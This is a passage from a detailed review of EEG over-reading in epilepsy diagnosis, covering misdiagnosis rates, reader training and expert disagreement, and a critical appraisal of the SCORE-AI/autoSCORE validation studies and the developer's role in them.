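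*The Over-Interpretation EEGs* (Benbadis, Tatum and Gieron, 2001) says epileptologists generally accept that overdiagnosis does more damage than underdiagnosis. This is a professional opinion rather than a measurement, and untreated epilepsy can injure or kill. But the argument is persuasive when applied to reading EEGs. If a discharge is missed, the doctor has to rely on the patient's history, which should be the main basis for the diagnosis anyway, whereas a false discharge can lead the doctor to diagnose epilepsy even when the history does not suggest it at all.

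### How often it happens

Amin and Benbadis (2019), in *The Role of EEG in the Erroneous Diagnosis of Epilepsy*, report that 25% to 30% of patients diagnosed with epilepsy whose initial drug treatment fails do not have the condition. In his 2017 talk, Benbadis estimated the share at 30% to 40% among patients with "intractable" epilepsy.

These figures describe patients whom other doctors refer because treatment has failed, so people without epilepsy are bound to be over-represented. Suppose doctors diagnose epilepsy in 1,000 people and are wrong about 100. If drugs fail in a third of the 900 who have epilepsy and in all 100 who do not, a referral centre will see 300 people with epilepsy and 100 without it. A quarter of its patients will have the wrong diagnosis, compared with a tenth of everyone diagnosed.

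Estimates of misdiagnosis outside referral centres vary. *Electroencephalography in the Diagnosis of Genetic Generalized Epilepsy Syndromes* puts the rate as high as 20% to 30% in general practice and outpatient clinics. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) reviewed 27 studies in *Frequency of a false positive diagnosis of epilepsy* and concluded that false diagnoses are common, but the rates differed too much between studies to support a single figure.

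Some wrong diagnoses of epilepsy come from a poor history alone. *Measuring expertise in identifying interictal epileptiform discharges* (Harid, Jing and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 25% of patients had a wrong diagnosis of epilepsy. Over-reading of EEGs contributed to 40% of those cases, or one in ten of all patients in the study.

In an audit of its own routine work, a Montreal hospital examined all 773 EEGs it had recorded in the first half of 2006 (Nguyen, Girard and colleagues, 2010, *Audit of EEG Reporting Temporal Abnormalities*). Eleven neurologists, four of them epileptologists, had written the reports, and 143 of the reports mentioned an abnormality in the temporal regions. Two epileptologists then read those 143 recordings twice, at least six months apart, and both called 45 of them normal each time.

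That is 31% of the reported temporal abnormalities and 6% of all the EEGs. The count is conservative because it excludes over-reading elsewhere on the scalp and any recording that either epileptologist was unsure about. The most common causes were a rhythmic temporal variant of drowsiness (18 recordings), other normal patterns of drowsiness (12) and wicket spikes (7). In four recordings, the reader had filtered the signal too heavily when muscle activity or electrode artefacts were present.

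Most of the 45 reports were hedged, many with words such as "irritative" or "potentially epileptic", and only two stated outright that there was an epileptic abnormality. Of the patients, 27 did not have epilepsy, 12 did, and the records of the other six were inadequate. The audit therefore shows that over-reading is common even in a teaching hospital. It does not show how many of the 27 went on to take drugs they did not need, or compare the error rates of the epileptologists and the other neurologists.

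### Whether training makes the difference

In *Interictal Epileptiform Discharge Detection in EEG in Different Practice Settings*, Halford, Westover and colleagues (2018) compared 19 academic readers with 16 private-practice neurologists. They asked each reader to mark every epileptiform discharge in 200 EEG segments, each 30 seconds long and from a different patient. Half the segments came from randomly chosen recordings, some with reported discharges and some normal. The researchers chose the other half to be difficult. Fifty of these contained discharges that were hard to interpret, and 50 contained harmless waves that an inexperienced reader could easily mistake for discharges.

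The team had no independent way to establish which waves were epileptiform, so it judged each reader against the others. Its main measure was the Brier score, a mean squared error where lower scores are better.

| Group | Median Brier score | Comparison group | Median Brier score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 0.0082 | Private practice | 0.022 | below 0.04 |
| Epilepsy certificate | 0.0064 | No epilepsy certificate | 0.012 | below 0.02 |
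| American Board of Clinical Neurophysiology certificate | 0.0074 | No such certificate | 0.012 | below 0.04 |
| At least 1.5 years of fellowship | 0.0078 | Less than 1.5 years | 0.012 | below 0.08 |

Workplace made the largest difference to performance. The academic readers also had more fellowship training, an average of 1.66 years against 0.50, but training was a weaker predictor. The paper's abstract lists it among the factors associated with better performance, although the difference was not statistically significant. Neither years in practice nor a second neurophysiology certificate, from the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology, made a difference.

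These factors are hard to separate. None of the private-practice readers held the epilepsy certificate, so comparing readers with and without it partly compares workplaces. The scoring also favoured academic readers, who made up more than half of the group that set the standard. However, the study may have overstated how well private-practice neurologists read EEGs. Only 16 of the 192 invited took part, and 31% of those 16 held a neurophysiology certificate, compared with 17% of everyone invited.

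A few readers did most of the over-marking. Of the 573 events that anyone marked, 364 were marked by only one or two readers, and six of the 35 readers accounted for about two-thirds of the events with a single mark. Fifteen readers each contributed two or fewer marks to those 364 events. If the same is true in clinics, finding and retraining the worst over-readers would do more good than giving every reader a general course.

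Harid and colleagues tested participants only on judging single waveforms, from the collection used in the phone contest described earlier. Each participant judged up to 1,000 waveforms. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of the eight specialists who had labelled the waveforms.

| Readers | Number | Median sensitivity | Median false alarm rate | Median area under the curve |
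|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with a fellowship | 9 | 80% | 18% | 0.89 |
| At least two years' experience, no fellowship | 7 | 81% | 27% | 0.85 |
| Novices | 13 | 72% | 40% | 0.74 |

The experienced readers without a fellowship recognised as many discharges as the experts but raised 50% more false alarms, as would be expected if lack of training led to over-reading. Still, experience alone closed about three-quarters of the gap in area under the curve between novices and experts. The groups were very small, and some of the experienced readers may have learned EEG through research rather than in a clinic. The false alarm rates would also be lower in practice, because the test deliberately included many waveforms on which the eight specialists had disagreed.

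Harid and colleagues used a simple model to separate readers' skill from their readiness to call a wave epileptiform. If a share *p* of the specialists call a wave epileptiform, the evidence that it is epileptiform is *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when they split evenly. A reader perceives *z* plus random error and reports a discharge if the result exceeds a personal threshold. Skilled readers make smaller errors, and over-readers have lower thresholds. Two readers can therefore be equally skilled and still write very different reports. Teaching readers to use a cautious threshold should be much easier than teaching them to see waveforms more accurately.

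### How far experts disagree

These studies measure untrained readers against a standard that is itself uncertain. Grant, Abdel-Baki and colleagues (2014), in *EEG interpretation reliability and interpreter confidence*, had six board-certified clinical neurophysiologists at one centre read 300 complete EEGs, with three readers for each recording. Each reader placed the recording in one or more of seven diagnostic categories. Readers agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.44) and, when they saw 50 of the recordings again, with their own earlier answers (0.59). Yet five of the six had a median confidence of at least 99% in their answers.

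Later studies used more readers or more material. The figures below are not directly comparable because the tasks differ and kappa depends on how it is calculated.

| Study | Task | Agreement between experts | Agreement with own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Classify 300 whole EEGs | kappa 0.44 | kappa 0.59 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Find epileptic activity in 143 EEGs | kappa 0.58 and 0.63 | kappa 0.80 and 0.60 |
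| Jing and colleagues | Judge 13,262 single waveforms | 72%, kappa 0.49 | not measured |
| Jing and colleagues | Find any discharge in 1,051 EEGs | 81%, kappa 0.69 | not measured |
| Yuan and colleagues | Find epileptiform abnormalities in 100 EEGs | not reported | 90% |

Jing, Herlopian and colleagues (2020), in *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms*, produced the waveform collection that Harid's team used. On average, their eight specialists agreed better about whole recordings than about single waves, which is reassuring because treatment rarely depends on one wave. But agreement varied widely between pairs of specialists, with one pair agreeing on 87% of the waveforms and another on only 38%. Harid and colleagues' figures for the same eight are more extreme: one recognised 29% of the waves that the majority accepted,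 and one accepted 70% of those that the majority rejected. All eight had completed at least a year of fellowship, and most of the experts in the study had trained at the same institution.

Agreement also looks worse when a study leaves out easy cases. Jing and colleagues cite earlier research in which all three experts agreed on 39% of recordings. The figure rose to 85% when the researchers included the recordings that all three considered free of discharges.

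An expert who reads the same EEG twice does not always reach the same conclusion. In *Intra-rater Reliability in EEG Interpretation by Experts*, Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts read 100 full-length EEGs twice, at least 60 days apart, without telling them that the recordings were the same. For one recording in ten, the experts changed their minds about whether there was an epileptiform abnormality. Those who felt most confident about recognising focal discharges were, if anything, less consistent at recognising them.

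Experts disagree about diagnoses as well as EEG traces. In *Noise in the diagnosis of epilepsy by experts* (2026), Nascimento, McLaren and colleagues gave 20 epileptologists the histories of 50 patients whose diagnoses had been established by video-EEG or at least six months of follow-up. Undecided experts could also see a brief EEG sample and a summary of any brain scan. Two experts disagreed on a patient's diagnosis 26% of the time, and experts who assessed the same patient twice reversed their diagnosis 16% of the time.

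In the case-by-case results, the experts matched the established diagnosis in an average of 71% of judgments, and they diagnosed epilepsy in about 26% of judgments on patients who did not have it. In 11 of the 50 cases, most judgments were wrong. These are not error rates for an ordinary clinic, because the study included many difficult cases and the experts saw EEG samples of only 10 to 20 seconds, much less than a doctor would normally have. But the results show that specialist training would not eliminate false diagnoses of epilepsy.

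Jing and colleagues argue that experts disagree because they set different thresholds for calling a wave a discharge, though they see much the same evidence in it. A single statistical model, with a threshold fitted to each expert, reproduced a median of 80% of their votes, and fitting a separate model to each expert did no better. If thresholds fully explained the disagreement, telling over-readers to be stricter would solve much of the problem.

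Studies of how experts judge whole recordings and patients suggest a cause of disagreement that is harder to fix. Grant and colleagues attributed only 4% of the variation in readings to general differences between readers, and 31% to readers reacting differently to particular EEGs. Nascimento and colleagues likewise found that once test results were available, the largest source of noise was each expert's own response to particular features of a case. Differences in readers' thresholds probably explain most of the disagreement about isolated waves, but less of the disagreement about whole recordings and patients.

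*Expert accuracy and inter-rater agreement of "must-know" EEG findings* found that experts' average accuracy ranged from 92% in the United States to 72% in India. Academic experts scored 82% and private-practice experts 77%. A program that performs "as well as an expert" could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on which experts its developers compared it with.

### What software learns from expert labels

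Developers almost always train EEG software on recordings that people have labelled, so the labellers' disagreements end up in the training data. In *The indispensable human factor in EEG-based artificial intelligence*, Nascimento and Westover (2026) argue that the datasets are too small to compensate for this. Developers of language models can dilute labelling errors with billions of examples, but EEG programs typically learn from tens of thousands of recordings or fewer. Video-EEG and long follow-up would provide better labels, but only some patients have them, so developers usually rely on expert consensus.

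Combining several experts' votes removes much of the effect of one unusually strict or lenient reader, and a program trained on the combined votes may match the consensus better than most individual experts do. Developers can also adjust a program's threshold, which is easier than changing a neurologist's habits. But voting cannot correct an error that most of the experts share, and a program that learns such an error will repeat it in every hospital that uses it.

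### A second reading by a specialist

Benbadis proposes having a specialist confirm EEG readings, and some evidence suggests that a second reading would catch errors. In *Real-world evaluation of an automated EEG spike detection software*, neurophysiologists at a specialist centre reported discharges in 62 of 484 EEGs. A senior clinician rejected nine of these reports, usually because the waves were artefacts, were harmless or did not meet the criteria. Experts often disagree, so the senior clinician may have been wrong about some of the nine. Less experienced first readers would probably make more errors than these specialists did.

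Halford and colleagues object that there are too few specialists. They estimate that about 650,000 outpatient routine EEGs were performed in the United States in 2013, and consider it impossible for fellowship-trained neurologists to interpret them all. They would rather improve the skills of existing readers and the software that assists them.

That objection looks overstated for the United States, given the workload estimate in the previous section. Specialists would also not have to check every recording. Since the main danger is over-reading, they could check only those reported to show discharges. If 13% of recordings were reported that way, as at the specialist centre, there would be about 83,000 to check a year, or 20 for each of the roughly 4,100 specialist certificates. Even if less experienced readers reported discharges three times as often, each specialist would have little more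 than one a week to check.

This cheaper system, which checks only positive reports, would not catch missed discharges. It would also need funding and enough specialists in the country to share the work. Nascimento and Westover expect that human specialists alone will never meet the worldwide demand for reliable EEG interpretation, and countries with only a handful of neurologists may be unable to run even this limited check.

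## SCORE-AI and the automated reading of routine EEGs

In countries with too few specialists even to check positive reports, software might provide the first or second reading. The best-known program for routine EEGs is SCORE-AI, which the Norwegian company Holberg EEG developed with hospitals in Norway and Denmark. It classifies a whole recording as normal or abnormal and names the type of abnormality. Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence* that it read routine EEGs as well as human experts did. There is good evidence that it agrees with experts, and promising evidence, though from very few patients, that it avoids the most harmful error, which is reporting epileptiform discharges in someone who does not have epilepsy.

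### Routine reports as training data

SCORE-AI grew out of SCORE, the system of fixed reporting choices described earlier. *Standardized Computer-based Organized Reporting of EEG* lists Sándor Beniczky and Harald Aurlien as its first two authors, and both also worked on SCORE-AI. Holberg EEG makes software in which doctors report an EEG by picking SCORE terms, and several Scandinavian hospitals had used it for years. The hospitals' reports already used a standard vocabulary, so the company could use them as labels without paying experts to annotate thousands of recordings again.

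Seventeen experts labelled the 30,493 EEGs in the development set, which dated from 2014 to 2020. The recordings lasted 33 minutes on average (Meglio, 2023, *AI Model SCORE-AI Shows Clinical Utility in Reading Abnormal EEGs*), and the patients' median age was 25. The researchers left out babies under three months and critically ill patients, whose EEGs look very different.

The training EEGs probably came from two hospitals, Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen and the Filadelfia epilepsy hospital in Denmark, but published accounts disagree. The Hospitalist reported a single centre, while a later review, *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy*, describes the training set as multicentre. The original paper's abstract calls the study as a whole multicentre but does not say which hospitals supplied the training data. The best evidence is the study protocol,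 Holberg EEG's *Evaluation of autoSCORE* (2022), which names Haukeland and Filadelfia as the sources of EEGs that the company had set aside for testing and states that Oslo University Hospital took no part in development. However, the protocol also lists Oslo among the hospitals whose reports were used to build the database.

SCORE-AI learned from readers at two hospitals, which is better than one but still few for a program meant for worldwide use. Readers at both used the same reporting software and may have shared habits, such as how readily they called a sharp wave epileptiform, which the program would have learned too.

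### From traces to a classification

SCORE-AI is a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise patterns by passing small filters along its input. In an EEG, one filter might respond strongly to a steep rise and another to a slow wave. Later layers combine these responses over longer stretches and more channels, so that a steep rise followed by a slow wave can count as a single pattern. During training, the computer compares the network's answer for each recording with the expert's label and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, so nobody has to write the filters by hand.

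The network also takes the patient's age and sex, because, as a human reader knows, what counts as a normal background changes with age.

The output is a set of probabilities. Holberg EEG sells the program as autoSCORE, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in January 2024 to assist qualified readers, and the company's summary, published by FDA (2024), lists the cut-offs. If the probability of an abnormality is below 11.5%, the program labels the recording normal. From there to 50.9% the label is "probable normal", up to 73.5% "probable abnormal", and above that "abnormal". For an abnormal recording, the program gives a separate probability for each of four types:

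- focal epileptiform: discharges from one region of the brain
- generalised epileptiform: discharges from both sides at once
- focal non-epileptiform: mainly slowing over one region
- diffuse non-epileptiform: mainly slowing of the whole background

One recording can have several types of abnormality. When the score for a type passes that type's cut-off, SCORE-AI also marks the stretches of EEG where it found the abnormality, so a reader can check them.

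The four types cover the findings that most affect treatment, but Tveit and colleagues' description of this as a comprehensive assessment somewhat overstates its scope. The program does not detect seizures, and the registration of a later study describes measurement of the posterior dominant rhythm as a new feature that still needed testing. A human report would include that rhythm and relate the findings to the referring doctor's question.

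### A hundred EEGs and eleven experts

In the first of three tests, 11 experts independently classified 100 EEGs, and their majority vote was the reference standard. The researchers had fixed the program and its cut-offs beforehand. The company's summary gives percentages for the result, which convert to these counts:

| Finding | Recordings with it, by majority vote | Found by SCORE-AI | False alarms |
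|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 57 | 57 | 5 of 43 |
| Generalised epileptiform | 15 | 15 | 5 of 85 |
| Focal epileptiform | 23 | 17 | 9 of 77 |
| Diffuse non-epileptiform | 24 | 21 | 13 of 76 |
| Focal non-epileptiform | 26 | 16 | 5 of 74 |

The program flagged every abnormal recording but was much less reliable at identifying the type of abnormality. It failed to identify focal discharges in about a quarter of the recordings that had them, and 9 of the 26 recordings it labelled as having them did not. The experts also found focal abnormalities harder. Their agreement, which Meglio reports as Gwet's AC1 (a statistic related to kappa), was 0.9 for generalised discharges but between 0.50 and 0.72 for the other categories.

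Tveit and colleagues call this test set multicentre. Under the protocol, 75 of the 100 EEGs came from Haukeland and Filadelfia, the hospitals that probably supplied the training data, and 25 came from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. (The company's summary lists 16 sites, perhaps counting the experts' hospitals.) None of the 100 patients' recordings had been used in training, but three-quarters came from equipment and technologists that had probably also produced training recordings. The result therefore shows little about how the program performs at other hospitals.

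### Nearly ten thousand EEGs from Oslo

The second test was a better check on that. It used 9,785 consecutive eligible EEGs from Oslo, which 14 experts had read as part of ordinary care. The experts knew the patients' histories, while the program was given only the recording and the patient's age and sex.

Agreement between SCORE-AI and the Oslo reports was 0.74 (AC1) for normal recordings, 0.95 for generalised discharges and between 0.64 and 0.87 for the other categories. For normal recordings and generalised discharges, this was within the range of agreement among the 11 experts on the 100 EEGs, and for the rest it was significantly higher. The higher figures are weak evidence that the program agreed with doctors better than they agreed with one another, because the two sets of recordings differed. The researchers had chosen the 100 EEGs to include plenty of each abnormality. Most abnormalities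 are rare in an ordinary hospital, and AC1 overstates agreement when nearly every recording lacks the finding.

Another dataset in the company's summary consists of 4,850 EEGs from one unnamed hospital, each with a report from a single expert. These EEGs may make up about half of the Oslo set.

| Finding | Share of the 4,850 EEGs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
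| Any abnormality | about 36% | 83.1% | 91.8% | 84.9% |
| Generalised epileptiform | 2.1% | 71.2% | 98.3% | 47.4% |
| Focal epileptiform | 4.3% | 62.5% | 95.0% | 35.8% |
| Diffuse non-epileptiform | 24.3% | 65.2% | 94.5% | 79.1% |
| Focal non-epileptiform | 10.0% | 65.2% | 88.4% | 38.3% |

The experts had reported generalised discharges in about 104 of these recordings. SCORE-AI found 74 of them and raised 82 false alarms. These counts give an AC1 of 0.98 but a kappa of only 0.56. A program that never reported a generalised discharge would also have an AC1 of 0.98, but its kappa would be zero. The 0.95 from Oslo is therefore almost no evidence of how well SCORE-AI recognises generalised discharges.

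Focal discharges are the bigger worry, because over-readers most often report sharp waves over the temporal regions. SCORE-AI labelled about 363 recordings as containing focal discharges, and the expert's report agreed in only 130. It also missed 78 of the 208 recordings in which the expert had reported them. In a second set of 1,315 EEGs held out from two hospitals, the program's sensitivity and specificity for focal discharges were almost the same, but its positive predictive value was higher, at 64.8%, mostly because focal discharges were more common in that set (14.5% of recordings).

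Some of the 233 false alarms may have been real discharges that the one expert reading the recording missed, or dismissed because the patient's history suggested something else. Experts disagree too often for one report to establish whether a discharge was real. But if most of the false alarms were real, the experts must have missed or dismissed focal discharges in at least 117 recordings while reporting them in 208, which is hard to believe.

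The program also missed a larger share of abnormal EEGs in patients under 22. Its sensitivity for any abnormality was 71.6% in this group and 85.0% in adults, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The company's summary suggests that the low prevalence of abnormal recordings among the young (16%) may have affected the result, but prevalence does not directly change sensitivity. A more likely explanation is that the program has a higher threshold for calling young patients' EEGs abnormal, because its specificity was also higher for them (95.8% against 89.2%). Missing more abnormalities in exchange for fewer false positives may be the wrong trade-off for a child with suspected absence epilepsy, because the EEG is essential to that diagnosis.

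*The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* suggests that programs of this kind are particularly good at identifying EEGs without discharges. SCORE-AI's results give this some support. The expert reported focal discharges in 4.3% of all the EEGs, but in only 1.7% of those where SCORE-AI reported none. The risk was therefore small to begin with, and the program removed a little over half of it. This could help a busy department decide which EEGs to read first, but it would be a poor reason to leave the others unread.

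### Sixty patients with a confirmed diagnosis

Agreement with experts cannot show whether a program repeats their mistakes. The third test avoided this problem by using patients whose diagnosis came from a video-EEG recording of their usual attacks. Kural, Jing and colleagues had already tested older programs on 20-minute routine EEGs from such patients in *Accurate identification of EEG recordings with interictal epileptiform discharges*. There were 60 patients, 30 with epilepsy and 30 with attacks of another kind, and every recording contained sharp-looking waves. Three experts read the same EEGs.

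SCORE-AI flagged 26 of the 30 patients with epilepsy and cleared 27 of the 30 without it. The majority of the experts flagged 28 and cleared 22. SCORE-AI was therefore right for 53 of the 60 patients, and the expert majority for 50.

Even the experts reported epileptiform discharges in eight of the people who did not have epilepsy, more than a quarter of that group, while the program reported them in three. If the program's advantage is real, it could prevent many wrong diagnoses.

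But the advantage comes from five patients, and the difference in specificity isn't significant by McNemar's exact test, the usual one for two readers of the same recordings. The test considers only the patients on whom the two disagreed. Even if SCORE-AI was right about all five and the experts were never right where it was wrong, p = 0.06, and any other split gives a higher value. *Rewiring the brain*, a later review, nevertheless calls the difference significant. It also places the result in a "representative" multicentre set, confusing these 60 patients with the 100 in the first test.

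Tveit and colleagues also compared SCORE-AI with three older programs (encevis, Persyst and SpikeNet) on these recordings. Persyst and encevis were more sensitive than SCORE-AI. Persyst flagged all 30 patients with epilepsy, encevis flagged 29 and SpikeNet flagged 20. *Rewiring the brain* describes SCORE-AI's sensitivity as comparable to that of the experts, who found two more cases than it did.

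High sensitivity is easy to achieve by flagging almost everybody, however, and the older programs' specificity ranged from 3% to 63%. The company's summary has a similar comparison on 58 EEGs, apparently the same collection without two of the recordings. There Persyst cleared one of the 28 recordings without discharges and encevis three. SpikeNet was therefore probably the one that reached 63%. (*Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales* describes its successor, SpikeNet2.)

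The 58-EEG comparison is somewhat unfair to the older programs, which are designed to mark possible discharges for a reader to accept or reject. A single mark anywhere in the recording counted as a positive result for encevis or Persyst. Meglio quotes Tveit and colleagues' figure of 0.73 false detections a minute for earlier programs, or about 15 in a 20-minute recording, so nearly every EEG would count as positive. A specialist might reject those 15 marks in a minute or two. Kural and colleagues had tested this kind of review, with human raters applying a strict definition of a discharge. The comparison does show that nobody should use encevis or Persyst as an unsupervised test for epilepsy, which matters wherever the reader cannot recognize false detections.

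### What a positive result would mean in a clinic

Half of the 60 patients had epilepsy. In most clinics the share would be lower, so a positive result would be less trustworthy. Suppose that 1,000 patients have an EEG, 100 of them have epilepsy, and sensitivity and specificity stay as they were in the test:

| Reader | Correctly flagged, of 100 | Wrongly flagged, of 900 | Positive predictive value |
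|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE-AI | 87 | 90 | 49% |
| Majority of three experts | 93 | 240 | 28% |
| A program that flags every case and clears 1 non-case in 30 | 100 | 870 | 10% |

About half of SCORE-AI's positive results would be wrong, compared with nearly three quarters of the experts'. A positive result from a program as unselective as the one in the last row would be useless to the doctor, because the patient's chance of having epilepsy would still be about 10%, the same as before the test.

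The 49% predictive value is very uncertain. With 27 of 30 correct, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. This uncertainty alone would put the predictive value between 27% and 82%.

A more basic problem is that a sample chosen for its sharp waves does not represent the patients a clinic sees. Many people with epilepsy have no sharp waves on their first EEG, and because no reader could flag those recordings, sensitivity is lower in a clinic. Specificity is higher there because many people without epilepsy also have EEGs without sharp waves, which any competent reader would clear. Both effects are absent from the chosen sample.

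An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that sharp waves that could be mistaken for epileptiform discharges, or really are such discharges, appear in half of the 100 patients with epilepsy and a fifth of the 900 without it, and that nobody flags a recording without them. SCORE-AI would then correctly flag 43 patients and wrongly flag 18, while the experts would correctly flag 47 and wrongly flag 48. The predictive values rise to 71% for SCORE-AI and 49% for the experts, but both now miss more than half of the patients with epilepsy. SCORE-AI still has the higher predictive value, and the gap is large in both versions. The 60 patients give some reason to believe in that gap, but not in either percentage.

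### The Montreal study

A program can learn the quirks of the equipment it was trained on, so the next step was to test SCORE-AI in another country. In *Generalizability of electroencephalographic interpretation using artificial intelligence*, Mansilla, Tveit and colleagues (2024) ran the unchanged program on EEGs from 104 patients in Montreal, aged 16 to 91, recorded on a make of machine not used in its development. Three local experts read the same EEGs. SCORE-AI's accuracy was 92% and the experts' was 94%, and they did not differ significantly on any measure or for any type of abnormality.

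The design made the task easier than ordinary practice. According to the study's registration, ISRCTN's *AI for epilepsy classification* (2024), researchers searched the hospital's records until they had filled quotas of one half for normal and one eighth for each of the four types of abnormality. A neurologist then picked a representative 25 minutes for each patient, which had to contain the main abnormality if the patient was in an abnormal group. The plan excluded patients who had more than one type of pathology or whose records were too thin to classify them. Patients in the normal group had conditions such as fainting or psychogenic seizures, confirmed by a recording of their usual attacks.

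The reference standard was the diagnosis from the monitoring unit or, for non-epileptiform abnormalities, the medical chart. (MDedge wrongly reported that the three experts set it.) This standard is a strength because it allows the program, in principle, to outperform the experts. But the selection removed most of the cases in which the EEG and the diagnosis disagree. It excluded people with epilepsy and a normal EEG, who are common in any clinic.

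The finding of "no significant difference" is also weak evidence that SCORE-AI is as good as the experts. It means only that the data couldn't rule out equal performance, which is common in small studies even when one reader is clearly worse. With 104 patients, a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from SCORE-AI being 9 percentage points worse to 5 points better. The results for individual types are even less certain, because each type had only 13 patients. If the program got 12 of the 13 right, its true success rate could be as low as 64%. To show that the program is as good as the experts, the researchers would need to set the largest deficit they would tolerate, say 5 points, and recruit enough patients to rule out anything bigger.

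The published confidence intervals, 90% to 94% for the program and 92% to 96% for the experts, are too narrow for 104 patients, which would give roughly 86% to 96% for the program. They would fit 520 separate decisions, one for each patient in each of the five categories. If the researchers counted this way, the program's 92% is the share of decisions it got right, not the share of patients it classified correctly, and many of those decisions were easy. For example, a program that never reported focal discharges would be right about them in 91 of the 104 patients.

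Outside specialists quoted in MDedge's *AI Matches Expert Interpretation of Routine EEGs* welcomed the study. But Wesley Kerr, an epileptologist who had handled the paper as an editor, asked for much larger studies that include rare conditions and patients with several abnormalities. Daniel Friedman of NYU Langone pointed out that specialty centres make unusually clean recordings, while less skilled technologists make most of the world's EEGs. A loose electrode or a tense jaw can also produce sharp waves, so SCORE-AI could perform much worse on poor recordings.

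### Errors on normal variants

The most worrying result in the Montreal study is that SCORE-AI misclassified 4 of 14 recordings with normal variants (29%), compared with 3 of 38 without them (8%). Mansilla and colleagues report p = .07 for the difference and conclude that the program performed well regardless of normal variants.

That conclusion does not follow, because the error rate was more than three times as high when variants were present and the study was too small to tell whether this was chance. If a study twice the size found the same rates, the p-value would be about .01. There is also good reason to expect a real difference, since wicket spikes resemble discharges closely enough to mislead a program as well as a person.

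The two groups total 52 recordings, half the sample. The abstract does not specify which half, though normal variants are of most interest in EEGs that were supposed to be normal. If these were the normal recordings, SCORE-AI classified 7 of the 52 (13%) as abnormal.

These errors matter most for readers without specialist training. An epileptologist who sees the program mark a run of wicket spikes can dismiss the mark, but a general neurologist already unsure about the waves may take it as confirmation. Trainees in the online test described earlier also struggled with normal variants, so the program may be least reliable where inexperienced readers most need help.

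A clinic could reduce this risk by treating an EEG as showing discharges only if the local reader and SCORE-AI both found them. On recordings like those of the 60 patients, the experts wrongly flagged 27% of people without epilepsy and SCORE-AI 10%. If their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag less than 3% of these people. If the program's errors all fell on recordings that the reader had also got wrong, the figure would be 10%, which is still much better than the reader alone. The clinic would miss more discharges, but that seems acceptable in most adult clinics because a doctor can still diagnose epilepsy from the history.

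MDedge's *AI-Assisted EEG Interpretation Is Here to Stay* reports that Kerr and Friedman both expect neurologists without epilepsy training to benefit from such programs. Kerr also noted that researchers had so far tested SCORE-AI only by itself, although doctors will use it alongside their own reading for a long time. A doctor may ignore a correct warning or defer to a mistaken one, so the accuracy of each alone does not determine their accuracy together.

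### The developer's part in the evidence

Holberg EEG was involved in all of these tests. The 2023 paper's first two authors, Jesper Tveit and Harald Aurlien, worked for the company, which also paid for the study's infrastructure. NEJM Journal Watch described the study as industry-funded. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of autoSCORE* (2022) lists Holberg EEG as sponsor and funder.

The Montreal study used patients and equipment from outside SCORE-AI's development, but its researchers were less independent. The investigators funded the study themselves, and someone outside both the clinical and AI teams analysed the results. However, Tveit, Aurlien and Beniczky were among the authors, and Holberg EEG ran the program on the recordings. Kural, who led the earlier study of 60 patients, is also an author of the SCORE-AI paper, as is Fábio Nascimento, whose surveys and tests of EEG readers appear in earlier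 sections. EEG is a small field, so it would be hard to find 11 willing experts who had never worked with one another.

In the test on 100 EEGs, Holberg EEG could not see the experts' answers until it had recorded the program's answers. In Montreal, the company received the recordings without the diagnoses. These precautions would have made it difficult for the company to bias either result directly.

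Blinding does not protect against favourable choices in the design, such as which patients to exclude and which results to stress. Registering a plan in advance helps prevent this, but the company submitted the registration of the 2023 tests on the day the study ended. The attached protocol, a fourth version from three weeks earlier, specifies 43 normal and 57 abnormal EEGs. The 11 experts' votes produced exactly that split, but the company's later summary gives the target as 40 and 60. Someone may have updated the plan to match the sample. This would not change the program's score, but it would make the protocol less useful as a record of what the researchers intended.

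*The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* reports that Natus, which sells EEG systems to hospitals, has since bought Holberg EEG. Natus now owns both autoSCORE and the NeuroWorks software that displays its results.

### Tests on longer recordings

The developer ran a newer test for version 2.0 of autoSCORE, which uses the same AI model and extends it to recordings longer than four hours. According to the summary in FDA (2025), the test used 80 EEGs, half from hospital monitoring and half from portable recorders, with the majority opinion of three experts as the reference standard. The program correctly classified 63 of the 68 abnormal recordings and 10 of the 12 normal ones. It also correctly classified 46 of the 49 recordings with epileptiform discharges and 24 of the 31 without them, whereas encevis correctly classified none of the 31.

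Twelve normal recordings are far too few to measure how often the program over-reads. The test was more informative about individual marks. Three experts looked at each stretch that autoSCORE had marked as epileptiform and decided whether it contained a discharge of the type the program had named. At least two of them agreed with 705 of the 1,375 marks, or 51%. They accepted more than 80% of the marks for slowing and other non-epileptiform abnormalities.

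So a program can classify a recording correctly even when half of the waves it marks as evidence are wrong. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn about this mismatch throughout the field in *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges*. The program ranks its marks by probability, and across all types of abnormality the experts accepted 83% of those it rated at 90% or more. A reader who looked only at the top few would see fewer mistakes. But checking the marks is meant to guard against a wrong classification, and it works only if the reader can recognise incorrect marks.

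In a convincing independent test, a team without ties to Holberg EEG or Natus would run the program on consecutive patients at ordinary hospitals, using video-EEG or long follow-up to establish the diagnosis. General neurologists would read each EEG with or without the program's output, in random order and some months apart. The main outcome would be how many people without epilepsy they reported as having discharges. If the true rate were 10% with the program and 20% without it, about 200 such people in each arm would probably be enough to detect the difference, and fewer if the same neurologists read every recording both ways.

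## SpikeNet2 and the automated detection of epileptiform discharges

Experts rejected about half of the stretches that autoSCORE had marked as epileptiform, although it classified most whole recordings correctly. Other programs focus on finding individual discharges. They search a recording second by second and mark each discharge, which a reader can then check, count or trace to a part of the brain. SpikeNet2, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in July 2025, makes far fewer false marks than its predecessor, but still enough that someone who can recognize them has to check its output.

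### Rare events and frequent look-alikes

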